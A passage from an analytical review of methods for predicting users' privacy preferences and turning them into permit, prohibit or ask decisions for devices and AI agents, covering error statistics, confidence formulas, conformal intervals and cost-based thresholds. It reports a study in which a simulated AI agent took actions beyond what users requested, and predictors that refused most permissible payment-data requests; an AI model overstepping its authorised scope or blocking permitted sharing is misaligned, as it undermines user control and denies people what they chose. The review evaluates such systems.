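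The predicted norms got better ratings than the random ones. The difference was statistically significant and equal to 24% of the gap between the random norms' average rating and a perfect 5. This is evidence that hard thresholds can produce norms that people prefer to random ones, which doesn't contradict the advice. To test the advice, the researchers would have had to compare hard thresholds with variable ones. Average ratings also don't show how many norms were badly wrong, and badly wrong norms are the main risk with a high PSD.

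The APD and the PSD don't settle this either. The figures for the regular version are consistent with anywhere from about 2% to 54% of predictions being off by at least 1 point, the smallest error that can reverse a norm with thresholds at −0.25 and 0.25. For instance, 46% of the predictions could be exact, 52% off by about 1 point and 2% off by 4 points. Whether the 52% are off by slightly more or slightly less than 1 point hardly changes the APD or the PSD, but it determines whether those errors can reverse a norm. The paper's histogram suggests that few errors were above 1 point, but it would be easy to count them and report the number.

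### Groups hidden in pooled figures

A single APD and PSD for all users can hide a group for whom the predictor does much worse. Suppose the predictions for 90% of users have an APD of 0.1 and those for the other 10% have an APD of 0.9, with a PSD of 0.05 in both groups. The pooled APD is 0.18. The pooled PSD² is the average PSD² within the groups plus the variance of the groups' APDs:

0.0025 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.0601

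The pooled PSD is the square root of this, or about 0.25. The predictor is accurate for most users and consistently wrong for the rest, possibly because of an offset that affects only them. Because the pooled figures suggest a low APD with a high PSD, a designer might introduce variable thresholds even though there are no scattered large errors.

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three language models predict how strongly 340 Americans agreed that vaccines are safe, using six facts about each person, including age, education and party. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average error of 0.97 points on a five-point scale, but its average error was much larger for Republicans (1.62) than for Democrats (0.60). A statistical model using the same six facts had an average error of 0.70 overall.

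The average signed error can also hide differences between groups. Gemini 3 Flash's predictions were only 0.05 points too favourable on average, but its average error was 0.58 for Democrats and 1.23 for Republicans. GPT-5.4-mini's predictions were 0.67 points too favourable, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's were 0.56 points too unfavourable, so a correction estimated for one model could make another's predictions worse.

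Accuracy differs much less between some groups. Flemings and Annavaram divided people by their privacy concerns and their experience with AI, and language models with personas were right 36.5% to 42.4% of the time across the five groups. Small groups can look unusual by chance, and Huang and Lee's least educated group had only 21 people. It is best to choose the groups before seeing the errors and to give an interval for each group's error.

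### From pattern to action

Several of the patterns below can occur together, for example when one group has a constant offset and the others don't.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low APD, low PSD | The predictor works, or nearly everyone gives the same answer | Compare with the item median and look at each group | Build norms by any method |
| Low APD, PSD above the APD | A few large errors, or one badly predicted group | Count the errors large enough to reverse a norm, overall and by group | Use variable thresholds if the errors are scattered, and treat a badly predicted group separately |
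| High APD, low PSD, signed errors mostly in one direction | Constant offset | Estimate the offset on separate answers, for each item and group | Subtract it and repeat the test |
| High APD, low PSD, signed errors in both directions, predictions near the middle | Divided population | Histogram of real answers and opposition index | Build no norms, and ask people or find out what separates the two sides |
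| High APD, predictions fall as real answers rise | Reversed scale | Plot predictions against real answers and check the wording of the scale | Correct the scale and repeat the test |
| High APD, high PSD | Too little data, inconsistent answers, or predictions at one end for a divided population | Vary the number of known answers and ask some people twice | Collect more data if the APD is still falling, otherwise change the method or ask |
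| Mean signed error near zero, but high APD in one group | Offsets that cancel out, or a group about which the predictor has little information | Mean signed error, APD and PSD for each group | Correct the group's offset if it has one, otherwise ask its members |

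## Judging single predictions and deciding when to ask

The APD and the PSD summarize thousands of predictions, but a norm depends on a single prediction. When a device predicts that Ruth rejects sharing her voice recordings, it has to estimate the prediction's reliability from the data behind it. If the estimate is too low, the device has to ask her.

### The 2023 confidence formula

Serramia and colleagues give each prediction a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score falls if the neighbours differ from the user or from each other:

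confidence = 1 − ρ × min(average separation, 1) − μ × min(neighbour spread, 1)

The average separation is the mean of the neighbours' separations from the user, and the neighbour spread is the standard deviation of their answers to the missing item. The weights ρ and μ add up to 1. Each part is capped at 1, so the score can't fall below 0.

Suppose the filter finds five neighbours for Ruth:

| Neighbour | Separation from Ruth | Answer on voice recordings |
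|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The prediction is the average answer, −0.5. The average separation is 0.4 and the neighbour spread is about 0.55. With equal weights, the confidence is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.53. If only the spread counts, it is 0.45.

Serramia and colleagues tested the score with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the predictions by confidence with their order by error. A correlation of −1 would mean that higher confidence always went with a smaller error. For each version of their experiment, they report the weights that gave the strongest correlation:

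| Version | ρ (separation) | μ (neighbour spread) | Rank correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0 | 1 | −0.67 |
| Medium | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.63 |
| Hard | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.74 |

These are fairly strong correlations, and neighbour spread did almost all the work. In the regular version, the best formula leaves out separation altogether.

The researchers chose the weights on the same predictions they used to calculate the correlations, which makes the score look better than it would on new data. The exaggeration is probably small in the regular version, which had 12,007 predictions and only one number to choose (μ is always 1 − ρ). It could be larger in the hard version, which had only 100 people. Serramia and colleagues suggest that a device could adjust the weights while in use, but it would need real answers to do that, so it would have to keep asking some users even when its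 confidence was high.

The other doubt is that the separation is capped at 1, and on the five-point scale a one-point difference on a single question is enough to reach the cap. If every neighbour disagrees with Ruth on at least one question, the separation part is at its maximum, whether they are nearly identical to her or her opposites. If the filter finds five perfect matches, it uses only those, and the part is 0. The part may therefore have been 0 or 1 for most predictions, and a quantity that varies so little can't help much in predicting the error. So the result doesn't show that closeness to the neighbours is irrelevant. A fairer test would use the average difference per shared question, without a cap.

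The formula also doesn't account for the amount of evidence. In the earlier example with three smart-speaker owners, the prediction for Ruth relied only on Tom, who had one answer in common with her. Their separation is 0 and a single answer has no spread, so the confidence is 1, the highest possible. Serramia and colleagues work out this case but don't comment on it.

Neighbour spread may also be low because nearly everyone gives the same answer to the item. The score would then separate easy questions from hard ones without showing whether the neighbours are good. That still helps in deciding when to ask, but a tester should check whether neighbour spread predicts errors better than between-person spread, which a designer can calculate without finding any neighbours.

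### Calibration and coverage

A rank correlation shows only that confidence scores are in roughly the right order, so a score of 0.53 can't be read as a 53% probability. A tester can turn scores into calibrated probabilities by checking what share of held-back predictions with similar scores led to the right norm.

Predictors that learn from other people's answers can be well calibrated. For example, *Empirical Bayes 1-bit matrix completion* (2026) hid half of about 99,000 film ratings, predicted whether each hidden rating was a 4 or 5, and reports calibration errors below 0.05 for its methods. But a system in everyday use may do worse. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared the predictions of the film website MovieLens with the ratings its members gave later. Films with a predicted five stars averaged 3.8, while those with a predicted four and a half averaged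 4.0, so a device that relied most on the highest predictions would have been wrong to do so.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the predictor is confident enough to decide without asking. A stricter confidence cut-off lowers the coverage and should raise the accuracy of the remaining decisions. Plotting one against the other gives a curve from which a designer can read the price of each extra point of accuracy. The curve doesn't always rise, though. Suppose a tester sorts 100 predictions into three bands:

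| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Coverage from this band up | Accuracy from this band up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 18 | 20% | 90% |
| Medium | 30 | 29 | 50% | 94% |
| Low | 50 | 35 | 100% | 82% |

Asking about the low band raises accuracy from 82% to 94%. Asking about the medium band as well lowers it to 90%, so the user answers more questions and gets worse decisions. Doku (2026) proved in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that a stricter cut-off never lowers accuracy if and only if no band is more accurate than the predictions above it. This is because the accuracy above the lower cut-off is a weighted average of the band's accuracy and the accuracy of everything above it, so dropping the band helps only if the band was worse.

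Doku then tried this on MovieLens ratings, using the number of available ratings as the measure of confidence. For users new to the system, setting aside more of the least certain predictions steadily lowered the RMSE, from 1.057 stars to 1.012 when 25% were set aside. When the model had to predict later ratings from earlier ones, setting aside 10% lowered the RMSE from 1.027 to 1.021, but setting aside 25% raised it to 1.035. The number of ratings shows where data is missing, but not whose tastes have changed. Disagreement between five models trained from different random starting points was a better measure, and setting aside 25% lowered the RMSE from 1.024 to 1.001. Even the largest of these improvements is only about 4%, which is small given that it requires setting aside a quarter of all predictions.

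### Permissions for AI agents

Wu and colleagues measured the trade-off on decisions much closer to norms. Their participants imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about tasks such as booking a flight. For each piece of data a task involved, they could choose to always share it, never share it, or share or withhold it this time and be asked again. To test their predictors, the researchers kept only the "always" and "never" answers, and only people who gave such answers in at least five tasks. This left 7,563 decisions by 181 people. The researchers divided the tasks into five parts and predicted the answers in each part from those in the other four.

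The collaborative filter was more elaborate than the 2023 one. It learned a list of numbers for each user and each request, and a prediction counted as confident if its score was far from the cut-off between allowing and denying. The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, generated its own confidence estimates.

| Predictor | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy when confident | Coverage when confident |
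|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filter | 83.3% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Language model | 84.4% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Both combined | 85.1% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

Of the 7,563 decisions, 5,244 were permissions, so a rule that always allows sharing would be right 69.3% of the time. The combined predictor is clearly better than that, but the filter alone is better when confident, with higher accuracy and slightly higher coverage. The language model's statements about its own confidence seem to be a weaker guide than the filter's scores. A designer who intends to ask about uncertain cases might therefore prefer the filter, except for new kinds of data. (The filter's figures may be slightly too high. Wu and colleagues set its cut-off in each part so that the rates of false grants and false denials matched, and both rates came out at 16.7%, which suggests that they used the test answers for this.)

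For every 1,000 requests, the combined predictor makes about 149 mistakes if it decides them all. If it decides only the 259 requests it can predict with high confidence, it makes about 15 mistakes, and the user has to answer a question about each of the other 741. Even if the user answers every question correctly, that is between five and six questions for each mistake avoided. Most of the questions are unnecessary, since the predictor would have decided about 82% of those 741 requests correctly.

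Another measure of a language model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) used this measure in a system where language models imitated individual survey workers. With a cut-off at 75%, the system accepted the model's answer to 51.1% of the questions and passed the rest to the worker. Coverage is about twice as high as in the permission study, but the two figures can't be compared directly because each depends on where the designers set the cut-off.

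Wu and colleagues also varied how much of each person's history the combined predictor could use. The table gives this history as the number of earlier tasks, and each task could involve several decisions. The accuracies marked "about" are calculated from the error rates.

| Earlier tasks | Accuracy | False grants | False denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
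| 2–8 | about 82% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 | about 84% | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Without any history, the predictor used only people's demographics, experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, and it was right less often than a rule that always allows sharing. A new user's device should therefore probably begin by asking. Adding history from the first few tasks brought the largest gain, 10.8 percentage points. After that, false denials levelled off while false grants kept falling, so more history might reduce false grants further.

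Accuracy also differed greatly between people, from 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of users to 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. Because the researchers grouped users by accuracy, and each person made only about 42 decisions, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 15 points even if everyone were equally predictable. The observed gap is 28 points, so some people are harder to predict. The worst-predicted users had slightly less history (9.4 tasks on average against 11.7), and more of them made very different decisions in different areas of life. One user shared data freely for travel, health and smart-home tasks but mostly refused for shopping, finance and social tasks, and the predictor was right about this person only 49% of the time.

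The filter's confidence was also less reliable for this group. Its high-confidence suggestions were right 99.5% of the time for the best-predicted fifth of people and 89.5% for the worst-predicted fifth. The language model usually followed a suggestion even when it was wrong. A single confidence cut-off therefore protected some people from wrong predictions much better than others.

The predictor did best where people agreed. The spread of decisions, which is 0.5 when people split evenly between allowing and denying, was 0.498 for account credentials and for employment details, and 0.489 for driver's licence numbers. It was only 0.125 for music listening history, so about 98% of people made the same choice. Predictions were right every time for hobbies and interests, but only 63.6% of the time for employment details and 59.1% for payment details. With payment details, the predictor refused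 87.5% of the requests that users would have allowed. Since the confident predictions may mostly concern data that nearly everyone is willing to share, a tester should also score the "always allow" rule on those requests.

The labels are also a problem. In a quarter of the questions, the researchers added data that the task didn't need. When participants mistakenly thought such data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time, and only 3% of participants never shared anything unnecessary. Wu and colleagues say they used only the necessary data in their later analyses, so the prediction test probably excluded these answers. If so, the test left out the requests an assistant most needs to refuse. People who misjudge what one task requires also seem unlikely to judge the next one reliably, and their "always share" answers may not be what they would want if they understood the request.

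On average, participants chose "always share" for 33.8% of the data and "never share" for 10.7%, so more than half of their answers included a wish to be asked again. Because of its choice of labels, the test doesn't measure whether the predictor can recognise these cases, in which deciding without asking would be wrong whatever the decision. Flemings and Annavaram kept all four options when they reused answers from 200 of these participants. They gave language models no past decisions, and the best model was right only 40.4% of the time across this study and four others.

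### Turning past errors into an interval

Conformal prediction uses errors on held-back answers to put an interval around each new prediction. The designer chooses in advance how often these intervals should contain the true answer. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the method works with any measure of error and any distribution of the data. The only condition is exchangeability, which means the new case comes from the same source as the old ones and could have appeared anywhere among them.

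Suppose a tester has one held-back answer from each of 99 people and has calculated the 99 errors. The designer wants intervals that contain the real answer 90% of the time. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) gives the general procedure, which is to multiply the desired hit rate by the number of errors plus one, and round up. Here that gives 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the tester sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. If that error is 0.6, every interval extends 0.6 to either side of the prediction.

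This works because, if Ruth's case is exchangeable with the other 99, her unknown error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99. Ties can only raise the hit rate. For a 99% hit rate, the tester would use the largest of the 99 errors. For any higher rate, 99 errors are too few, and the interval has to cover the whole scale.

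If the prediction for Ruth is −0.7, the interval runs from −1.3 to −0.1. Of the five possible answers, only −1 and −0.5 fall inside it, and both are rejections, so the device can prohibit sharing. If the prediction is −0.1, the interval runs from −0.7 to 0.5 and contains −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Ruth might reject or approve, so the device should ask her.

In this basic form, every interval has the same width, however much the neighbours disagree. *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals* (2025) uses a version with varying widths, which would combine well with the 2023 confidence score. The tester divides each error by the neighbour spread plus a small constant, say 0.1, and takes the 90th of the resulting ratios. If that ratio is 1.5, a prediction with a neighbour spread of 0.5 gets an interval of 0.9 to either side, and one with unanimous neighbours gets 0.15.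 Without the constant, unanimous neighbours would produce an interval of zero width. If neighbour spread is a poor guide to the error, the hit rate stays at 90% but the intervals are wider than necessary.

However, the guarantee covers only the average hit rate across all users. That rate is still 90% if the intervals contain the real answer for 97% of predictions about nine tenths of users and 27% of predictions about the rest. Varying the widths may narrow this difference but doesn't guarantee a hit rate for any particular user. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which tests models that rate answers about images, describes a partial remedy, which is to sort the cases into groups and calculate a separate width for each. This gives a guarantee for each group, but not for each person within it. Calculating a width for Ruth alone would take at least nine of her own held-back answers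 for a 90% hit rate, and with only nine the width would equal her largest error.

Another way to group cases is by the real answer, as *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) describes for classification in general. For norms, this would mean calibrating separately on people who really rejected an item. The device would keep "reject" among Ruth's possible answers unless her case looked more like an approval than 90% of the real rejections did. If it granted permission only after ruling out "reject", it would grant at most about 10% of the requests that users would refuse. This limit is more useful than an overall hit rate because it applies directly to false grants.

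The overall hit rate can also mislead a designer because it covers all predictions, including those on which the device asks the user. Suppose the intervals miss 10% of the time and the device decides only 20% of requests itself. If all the misses fell among those requests, half of the device's decisions could be wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention* therefore aims for a guarantee about the cases the system answers.

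Exchangeability can also fail. If people's attitudes change after calibration, the old errors are no longer a fair sample of the new ones. Errors about the same person also tend to be similar, so the example uses one answer per person. The 347 test participants in the 2023 experiment would be enough for a first trial.

Recent work on ratings mostly concerns language models that grade text. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) puts conformal intervals around such grades on a scale from 1 to 5, and *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) puts them around the grades of several models that grade together. Both adapt the intervals to a whole-number scale. One method in the 2025 paper can produce a set with a gap, such as "1 or 5", and the paper fills the gap to get a single interval. For preferences, it would be better to keep the gap because it shows that the population is divided, which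 "anything from 1 to 5" would hide.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) comes closer to norms because it uses people's own film ratings to choose between two actions. Recommending a film earns its rating minus 3, so recommending one the user would rate 1 loses two points, and not recommending it earns nothing. The method bases its choice on the lowest rating in the prediction set. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, it reduced what the paper calls critical errors by 75% and average utility by 15%. A device that shares data could similarly give up some convenience to avoid most of the worst mistakes.

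### Whether the answer will be better than the prediction

Low confidence in a prediction is a reason to ask the user only if their answer is likely to be more accurate. Chen and colleagues tested this with film ratings. MovieLens had asked its members how they expected to rate films they had not seen, and 551 of these guesses came at least a day before the member's real rating. The guesses were off by 0.61 stars on average, while the best of several recommender systems was off by 0.72. Adding the guess to all the information available to the systems cut the mean squared error by 26%.

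Members' earlier guesses about other films could not replace a guess about the film in question, so asking about the decision at hand is best. Members' stated confidence added little. On old films with many ratings, the recommender systems did as well as the members or better, which suggests saving questions for items on which few other people have given answers. These results come from a small and selective sample, since only 2% of the guesses led to a later rating and people mostly watch films they expect to like. Members also ignored 98.8% of the prompts. A device that can't continue without permission will get more answers, but many may be careless approvals, which prediction was meant to avoid.

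A device can also decide when to ask without a numerical confidence score. In *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025) let an assistant act only if one of the user's earlier decisions implies the answer to the new request. Otherwise, it asks. If Ruth let her bank have her full social security number to open an account, she would presumably also let it have part of the number for the same purpose. The researchers tested this method on data that included the smart-assistant survey, and compared it with showing a language model the past decisions. They scored permissions with F1, which combines the share of predicted permissions that were right with the share of the user's actual permissions that the system found. The new method closed up to 40.6% of the gap between the language model's score and a perfect one, and it still worked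 with only 20 earlier decisions.

This approach lets Ruth see which earlier decision led to the new one. However, a language model decides which data counts as more sensitive, and Ruth may disagree. She may also regret the earlier decision, in which case the new one would repeat her mistake.

People judge requests by more than predictability. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also considered how risky an action was, whether they could undo it, and whether it matched what they had asked for. A device could predict with 95% confidence that Ruth would allow it to delete a folder, and she might still want it to ask. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) points out that automatic permissions also make it harder for users to see and control what happens. A device that asks less often should therefore keep a list of the decisions it made without asking, so that Ruth can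 find and reverse the wrong ones.

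## Choosing the thresholds that turn predictions into norms

A device needs thresholds to decide which predictions are clear enough to become norms. Serramia and colleagues describe three kinds of threshold and let the designer choose the value of each.

### Three kinds of threshold

Hard thresholds are two fixed numbers, one between −1 and 0 for prohibitions and one between 0 and 1 for permissions. They don't depend on how a prediction came about. Suppose four of Ruth's neighbours answer 1 about an item and the fifth answers −1. The average is 0.6, so a device with a permission threshold of 0.25 permits the action. If four neighbours answer 0.5 and the fifth answers 1, nobody objects, but the average is still 0.6 and the device again permits the action.

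Confidence-based thresholds can separate these cases. They lie at the ends of the scale when the device has no confidence in a prediction and move towards the middle as confidence rises:

prohibition threshold = −1 + confidence / 3

permission threshold = 1 − 2 × confidence / 3

If confidence depends only on how much the neighbours' responses vary, it is 0.2 when one of the five neighbours objects. The permission threshold is then 0.87, so the device sets no norm. When all five approve, confidence is 0.8 and the threshold falls to 0.47, so the device permits the action.

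| Confidence | Prohibit at or below | Permit at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |

With these formulas, a device permits more readily than it prohibits. If all five neighbours answer 0.5, the device permits the action, but if all five answer −0.5, it makes no norm even at full confidence, because −0.5 is above the prohibition threshold of −0.67. Serramia and colleagues give no reason for the difference. A designer who cares more about privacy could swap the two fractions, so that at full confidence the device prohibits at −0.33 and permits only at 0.67.

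Thresholds can also depend on the context. Serramia and colleagues suggest moving the prohibition threshold closer to 0 in sensitive contexts, but give no formula. In their informal paper, they propose treating a context as sensitive if it often appears in users' prohibitions, and say it may be better to ask the user in such cases. Wu and colleagues suggest separate confidence cut-offs for each user or area of life. Their participants chose "never share" for 2.9% of the data in entertainment tasks but 16.9% in finance, so a single cut-off would probably suit one of these areas badly.

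*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user requested. A device could therefore use a stricter threshold for actions outside the current request.

### What the average error says about wrong norms

In the regular version of the 2023 test, the filter's APD was 0.298 and its PSD was 0.338 on the scale from −1 to 1. These two figures limit how often a clear prediction can have the wrong sign. Cantelli's inequality gives the largest possible share of values that exceed their average by at least some amount k, whatever the shape of the distribution. Applied to prediction distances, it is

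share of distances of at least APD + k ≤ PSD² / (PSD² + k²)

Suppose the filter predicts −0.8. For the real preference to be positive, the prediction must be off by more than 0.8, so k is 0.8 − 0.298 = 0.502. The probability of this is at most 0.114 / (0.114 + 0.252), or about 31%.

That is a loose limit, partly because it allows for real preferences just above 0. On a five-point survey scale, the lowest approving answer is 0.5, so a prediction of −0.8 must be off by at least 1.3. This reduces the limit to about 10%. The same calculation for other predictions gives:

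| Prediction | Distance to the lowest approving answer | Largest possible chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 36% |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 19% |
| −0.8 | 1.3 | 10% |
| −1 | 1.5 | 7% |

These limits assume that errors are alike at every predicted value, which the published figures can't confirm because they average over all predictions. If a tenth of the predictions were near −0.8, all the errors of 1.3 or more could be among them, and every one of those predictions could be wrong. The true chance could also be far below 10%, since few of the filter's errors were larger than 0.5 on this scale. The inequality is therefore mainly useful when a paper reports only the APD and the PSD. A tester with the held-back answers can count the wrong norms directly.

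### Counting wrong and missing norms

False grants and false denials come from two kinds of wrong norm, false permissions and false prohibitions. A norm is missing if the person has a clear preference but the device makes no norm from its prediction. To count all three, the tester applies the thresholds to held-back cases and compares the results with people's real answers. Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions:

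| | Person rejects | Person is neutral | Person approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device prohibits | 300 | 40 | 30 |
| No norm | 120 | 80 | 130 |
| Device permits | 20 | 30 | 250 |

There are 20 false permissions, 30 false prohibitions and 250 missing norms. Missing norms lead to questions rather than mistakes, but they show how much work the device leaves to the user.

The 20 false permissions are 2% of all predictions, 4.5% of the 440 items that people reject and 6.7% of the 300 permissions. Published rates use different denominators. Wu and colleagues report a false-grant rate of 15.2%, which is a share of the requests that users would refuse. The same mistakes are 7.2% of the permissions their predictor gave.

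Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, asked 307 smartphone users to describe their privacy preferences in their own words and to decide whether apps should get access to data such as contacts or location. GPT-4o then decided the same requests using each person's description. Of its 14,682 decisions, 10.4% were false permissions and 19.2% were false prohibitions. Because these percentages are shares of all decisions, comparing the 10.4% with either of Wu and colleagues' figures would be misleading.

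### Setting thresholds from costs

To decide how many false prohibitions are worth accepting to avoid one false permission, the designer has to put a number on how bad each kind of mistake is, as well as count the mistakes. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule: choose the action with the lowest expected loss. This can mean acting on the less likely possibility, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

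Horvitz applied this reasoning in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* to LookOut, a program that used an email to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and the benefits and drawbacks of each action, LookOut did nothing, asked the user or opened the calendar.

Suppose a false permission costs 10, a false prohibition costs 1 and a question costs 0.5. The numbers are only illustrative, and multiplying them all by the same amount would change nothing. If q is the chance that Ruth objects to an action, the expected costs are:

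- permit: 10 × q
- prohibit: 1 × (1 − q)
- ask: 0.5

Permitting has a lower expected loss than asking if q is below 5%, and prohibiting has a lower expected loss than asking if q is above 50%. In between, the device should ask. If it couldn't ask, it would permit the action when q is below 1/11, or about 9%, and prohibit it otherwise. At exactly 1/11, permitting and prohibiting both have an expected loss of about 0.91, so asking is never worthwhile if its loss is greater than that.

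Designers can also use losses to set thresholds for each context. If sharing a passport number against Ruth's wishes has a loss of 100, the device should permit it only when q is below 0.5%. If a false prohibition has a loss of 5 because it makes a booking fail, the device should prohibit sharing only when q is above 90%.

To apply the rule, the designer has to know how likely an objection is at each predicted value. A tester can group held-back predictions by value and count the objections in each group. With invented figures and the original costs, the result might be:

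| Prediction | People who object | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 92% | Prohibit |
| −0.5 to 0 | 60% | Prohibit |
| 0 to 0.5 | 22% | Ask |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 8% | Ask |
| 0.75 to 1 | 3% | Permit |

The prohibition threshold is then 0 and the permission threshold is 0.75, so this device prohibits much more readily than it permits, whereas the 2023 formulas do the reverse. Each group needs enough data. Even if none of the people asked in a group object, it takes answers from about 60 of them to show with 95% confidence that less than 5% of the whole group objects.

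The APD and the PSD can't replace this count. By Cantelli's inequality, the 2023 figures allow up to a 7% chance of objection even when the filter predicts 1, so they would never justify a permission at these costs.

### What the rule implies for real predictors

Groschupp and colleagues tried separate thresholds for permissions and prohibitions. When they required 100% confidence to permit and 50% to prohibit, the model decided 64.3% of the requests and made no false permissions. About 30% of its decisions were false prohibitions.

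With the thresholds applied, the model made no false permissions, but this is less impressive because it probably permitted almost nothing. Users denied 56% of all requests. Subtracting the model's false permissions from that figure and adding its false prohibitions shows that the model denied about 65% without thresholds. Keeping all those denials and asking users about everything else would therefore give a coverage close to the observed 64.3%.

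That may still be a sensible policy. The table below applies the penalties of 10, 1 and 0.5 to both studies and treats users' own decisions as correct. For Wu and colleagues, the last row uses the combined predictor's high-confidence decisions. They don't report how many of the mistakes in those decisions were false permissions, so the penalty in that row is a range.

| Cost per 100 requests | Phone permissions (Groschupp and colleagues) | AI agents (Wu and colleagues) |
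|---|---|---|
| Predictor decides everything | 123 | 57 |
| Device always asks | 50 | 50 |
| Device prohibits everything | 44 | 69 |
| Predictor decides some requests, device asks about the rest | 37 | 39–52 |

In both studies, letting the predictor decide everything leads to a greater loss than always asking. For phone permissions, prohibiting everything leads to a smaller loss than always asking, because users denied more than half of them, but it is the worst policy for AI agents. Using the combined predictor's high-confidence decisions would probably reduce the loss compared with always asking, unless nearly all the mistakes in those decisions are false permissions. Full automation would look much better if false permissions were assigned a smaller loss, so a designer should test how much the choice of policy depends on the assumed losses.

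### When people's answers are unreliable

The cost rule assumes that people always answer questions correctly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group of 35 first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. When their rules led to a question about one of the seven actions, they approved it 67% of the time. People who decided on every action separately approved these seven actions 40% of the time.

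Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since people can welcome something they didn't request. In the group with standing rules, all 31 people asked about a call to the airport to confirm the flight approved it. But 17 of the 23 asked about letting the agent read private messages also approved, though the task didn't require it.

Suppose a fifth of the people who would object after some thought approve when the device asks. The expected cost of a question rises to 0.5 + 10 × 0.2 × q, or 0.5 + 2q. The device should then permit without asking when q is below 6.25% instead of 5%, and prohibit without asking when q is above about 17% instead of 50%. Careless approvals therefore mostly widen the range in which the device should prohibit without asking.

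A device may have better options than permitting, prohibiting or asking. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) suggests that an uncertain assistant could also make a suggestion, keep observing or choose a reversible alternative. For example, it could prepare a booking without paying for it. A mistake then does less harm, so the device can go ahead even when the chance of objection is higher.

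### Whether a prediction can count as permission

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that act without being told to, argues that a system must verify permission and not infer it from behaviour. In its framework, the system keeps a record of what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when. Only verified consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal can alter that record. On this view, a system that predicts a 99% chance that a user would agree to share her address still doesn't have her permission.

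Serramia and colleagues partly anticipate the objection in their informal paper, where a device can skip the question only if the user has agreed to let it decide. Such an agreement could satisfy Tang and colleagues if it specified the data and purposes it covers. The permission threshold would then apply only within those limits. Predicted prohibitions are less of a problem because they don't release any data, though the user still needs a way to overrule them.

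### Whether people accept predicted norms

In the 2023 user study, 47 participants rated 141 predicted norms and 141 random ones, and the predicted norms scored higher (t = 2.88, p = 0.003). If the random norms had averaged 3 out of 5, closing 24% of the gap to a perfect score would put the predicted norms at about 3.5.

Each of the 47 participants rated six norms, so treating the 282 ratings as independent could overstate the evidence. Serramia and colleagues don't say how they handled this, but their reported p-value matches a one-sided test on each participant's average rating, which would have accounted for the repeated ratings. Treating the ratings as independent would give a p-value of about 0.002 in a one-sided test or 0.004 in a two-sided one. The reported result therefore probably doesn't depend on wrongly assuming independence.

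The random controls are a bigger limitation. A random norm can prohibit something almost everyone wants or permit something almost everyone rejects, so even a predictor that ignored the individual could beat it. A better control would give each participant the norm that most other people prefer. The researchers also don't report which thresholds they used or how many neutral predictions they replaced, so the study doesn't show how many questions the norms would save.

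It also lacks a realistic upper limit. Serramia and colleagues think that even norms based on people's real preferences would be very unlikely to average 5, partly because participants considered things outside the scenario. Adding norms based on each participant's own stated answers would show what rating to expect from perfect predictions.

Groschupp and colleagues collected more evidence on acceptance. They showed participants up to eight of the model's decisions with its reasons, and got 1,298 responses. Where the model had made the same decision as the user, 99% of responses agreed with it. Where one had allowed access and the other had denied it, 49% agreed with the model and 42% disagreed, while the rest were unsure. Agreement depended strongly on the direction:

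| User's first decision | Model's decision | Responses that agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Deny | 60% |
| Deny | Allow | 27% |

This suggests that people forgive a false prohibition more easily than a false permission, which supports stricter thresholds for permissions. However, participants had read the model's reasons before responding, so the study can't separate correct decisions from persuasive explanations, as Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge. Showing some participants equally fluent arguments for the opposite decision would help separate the two.

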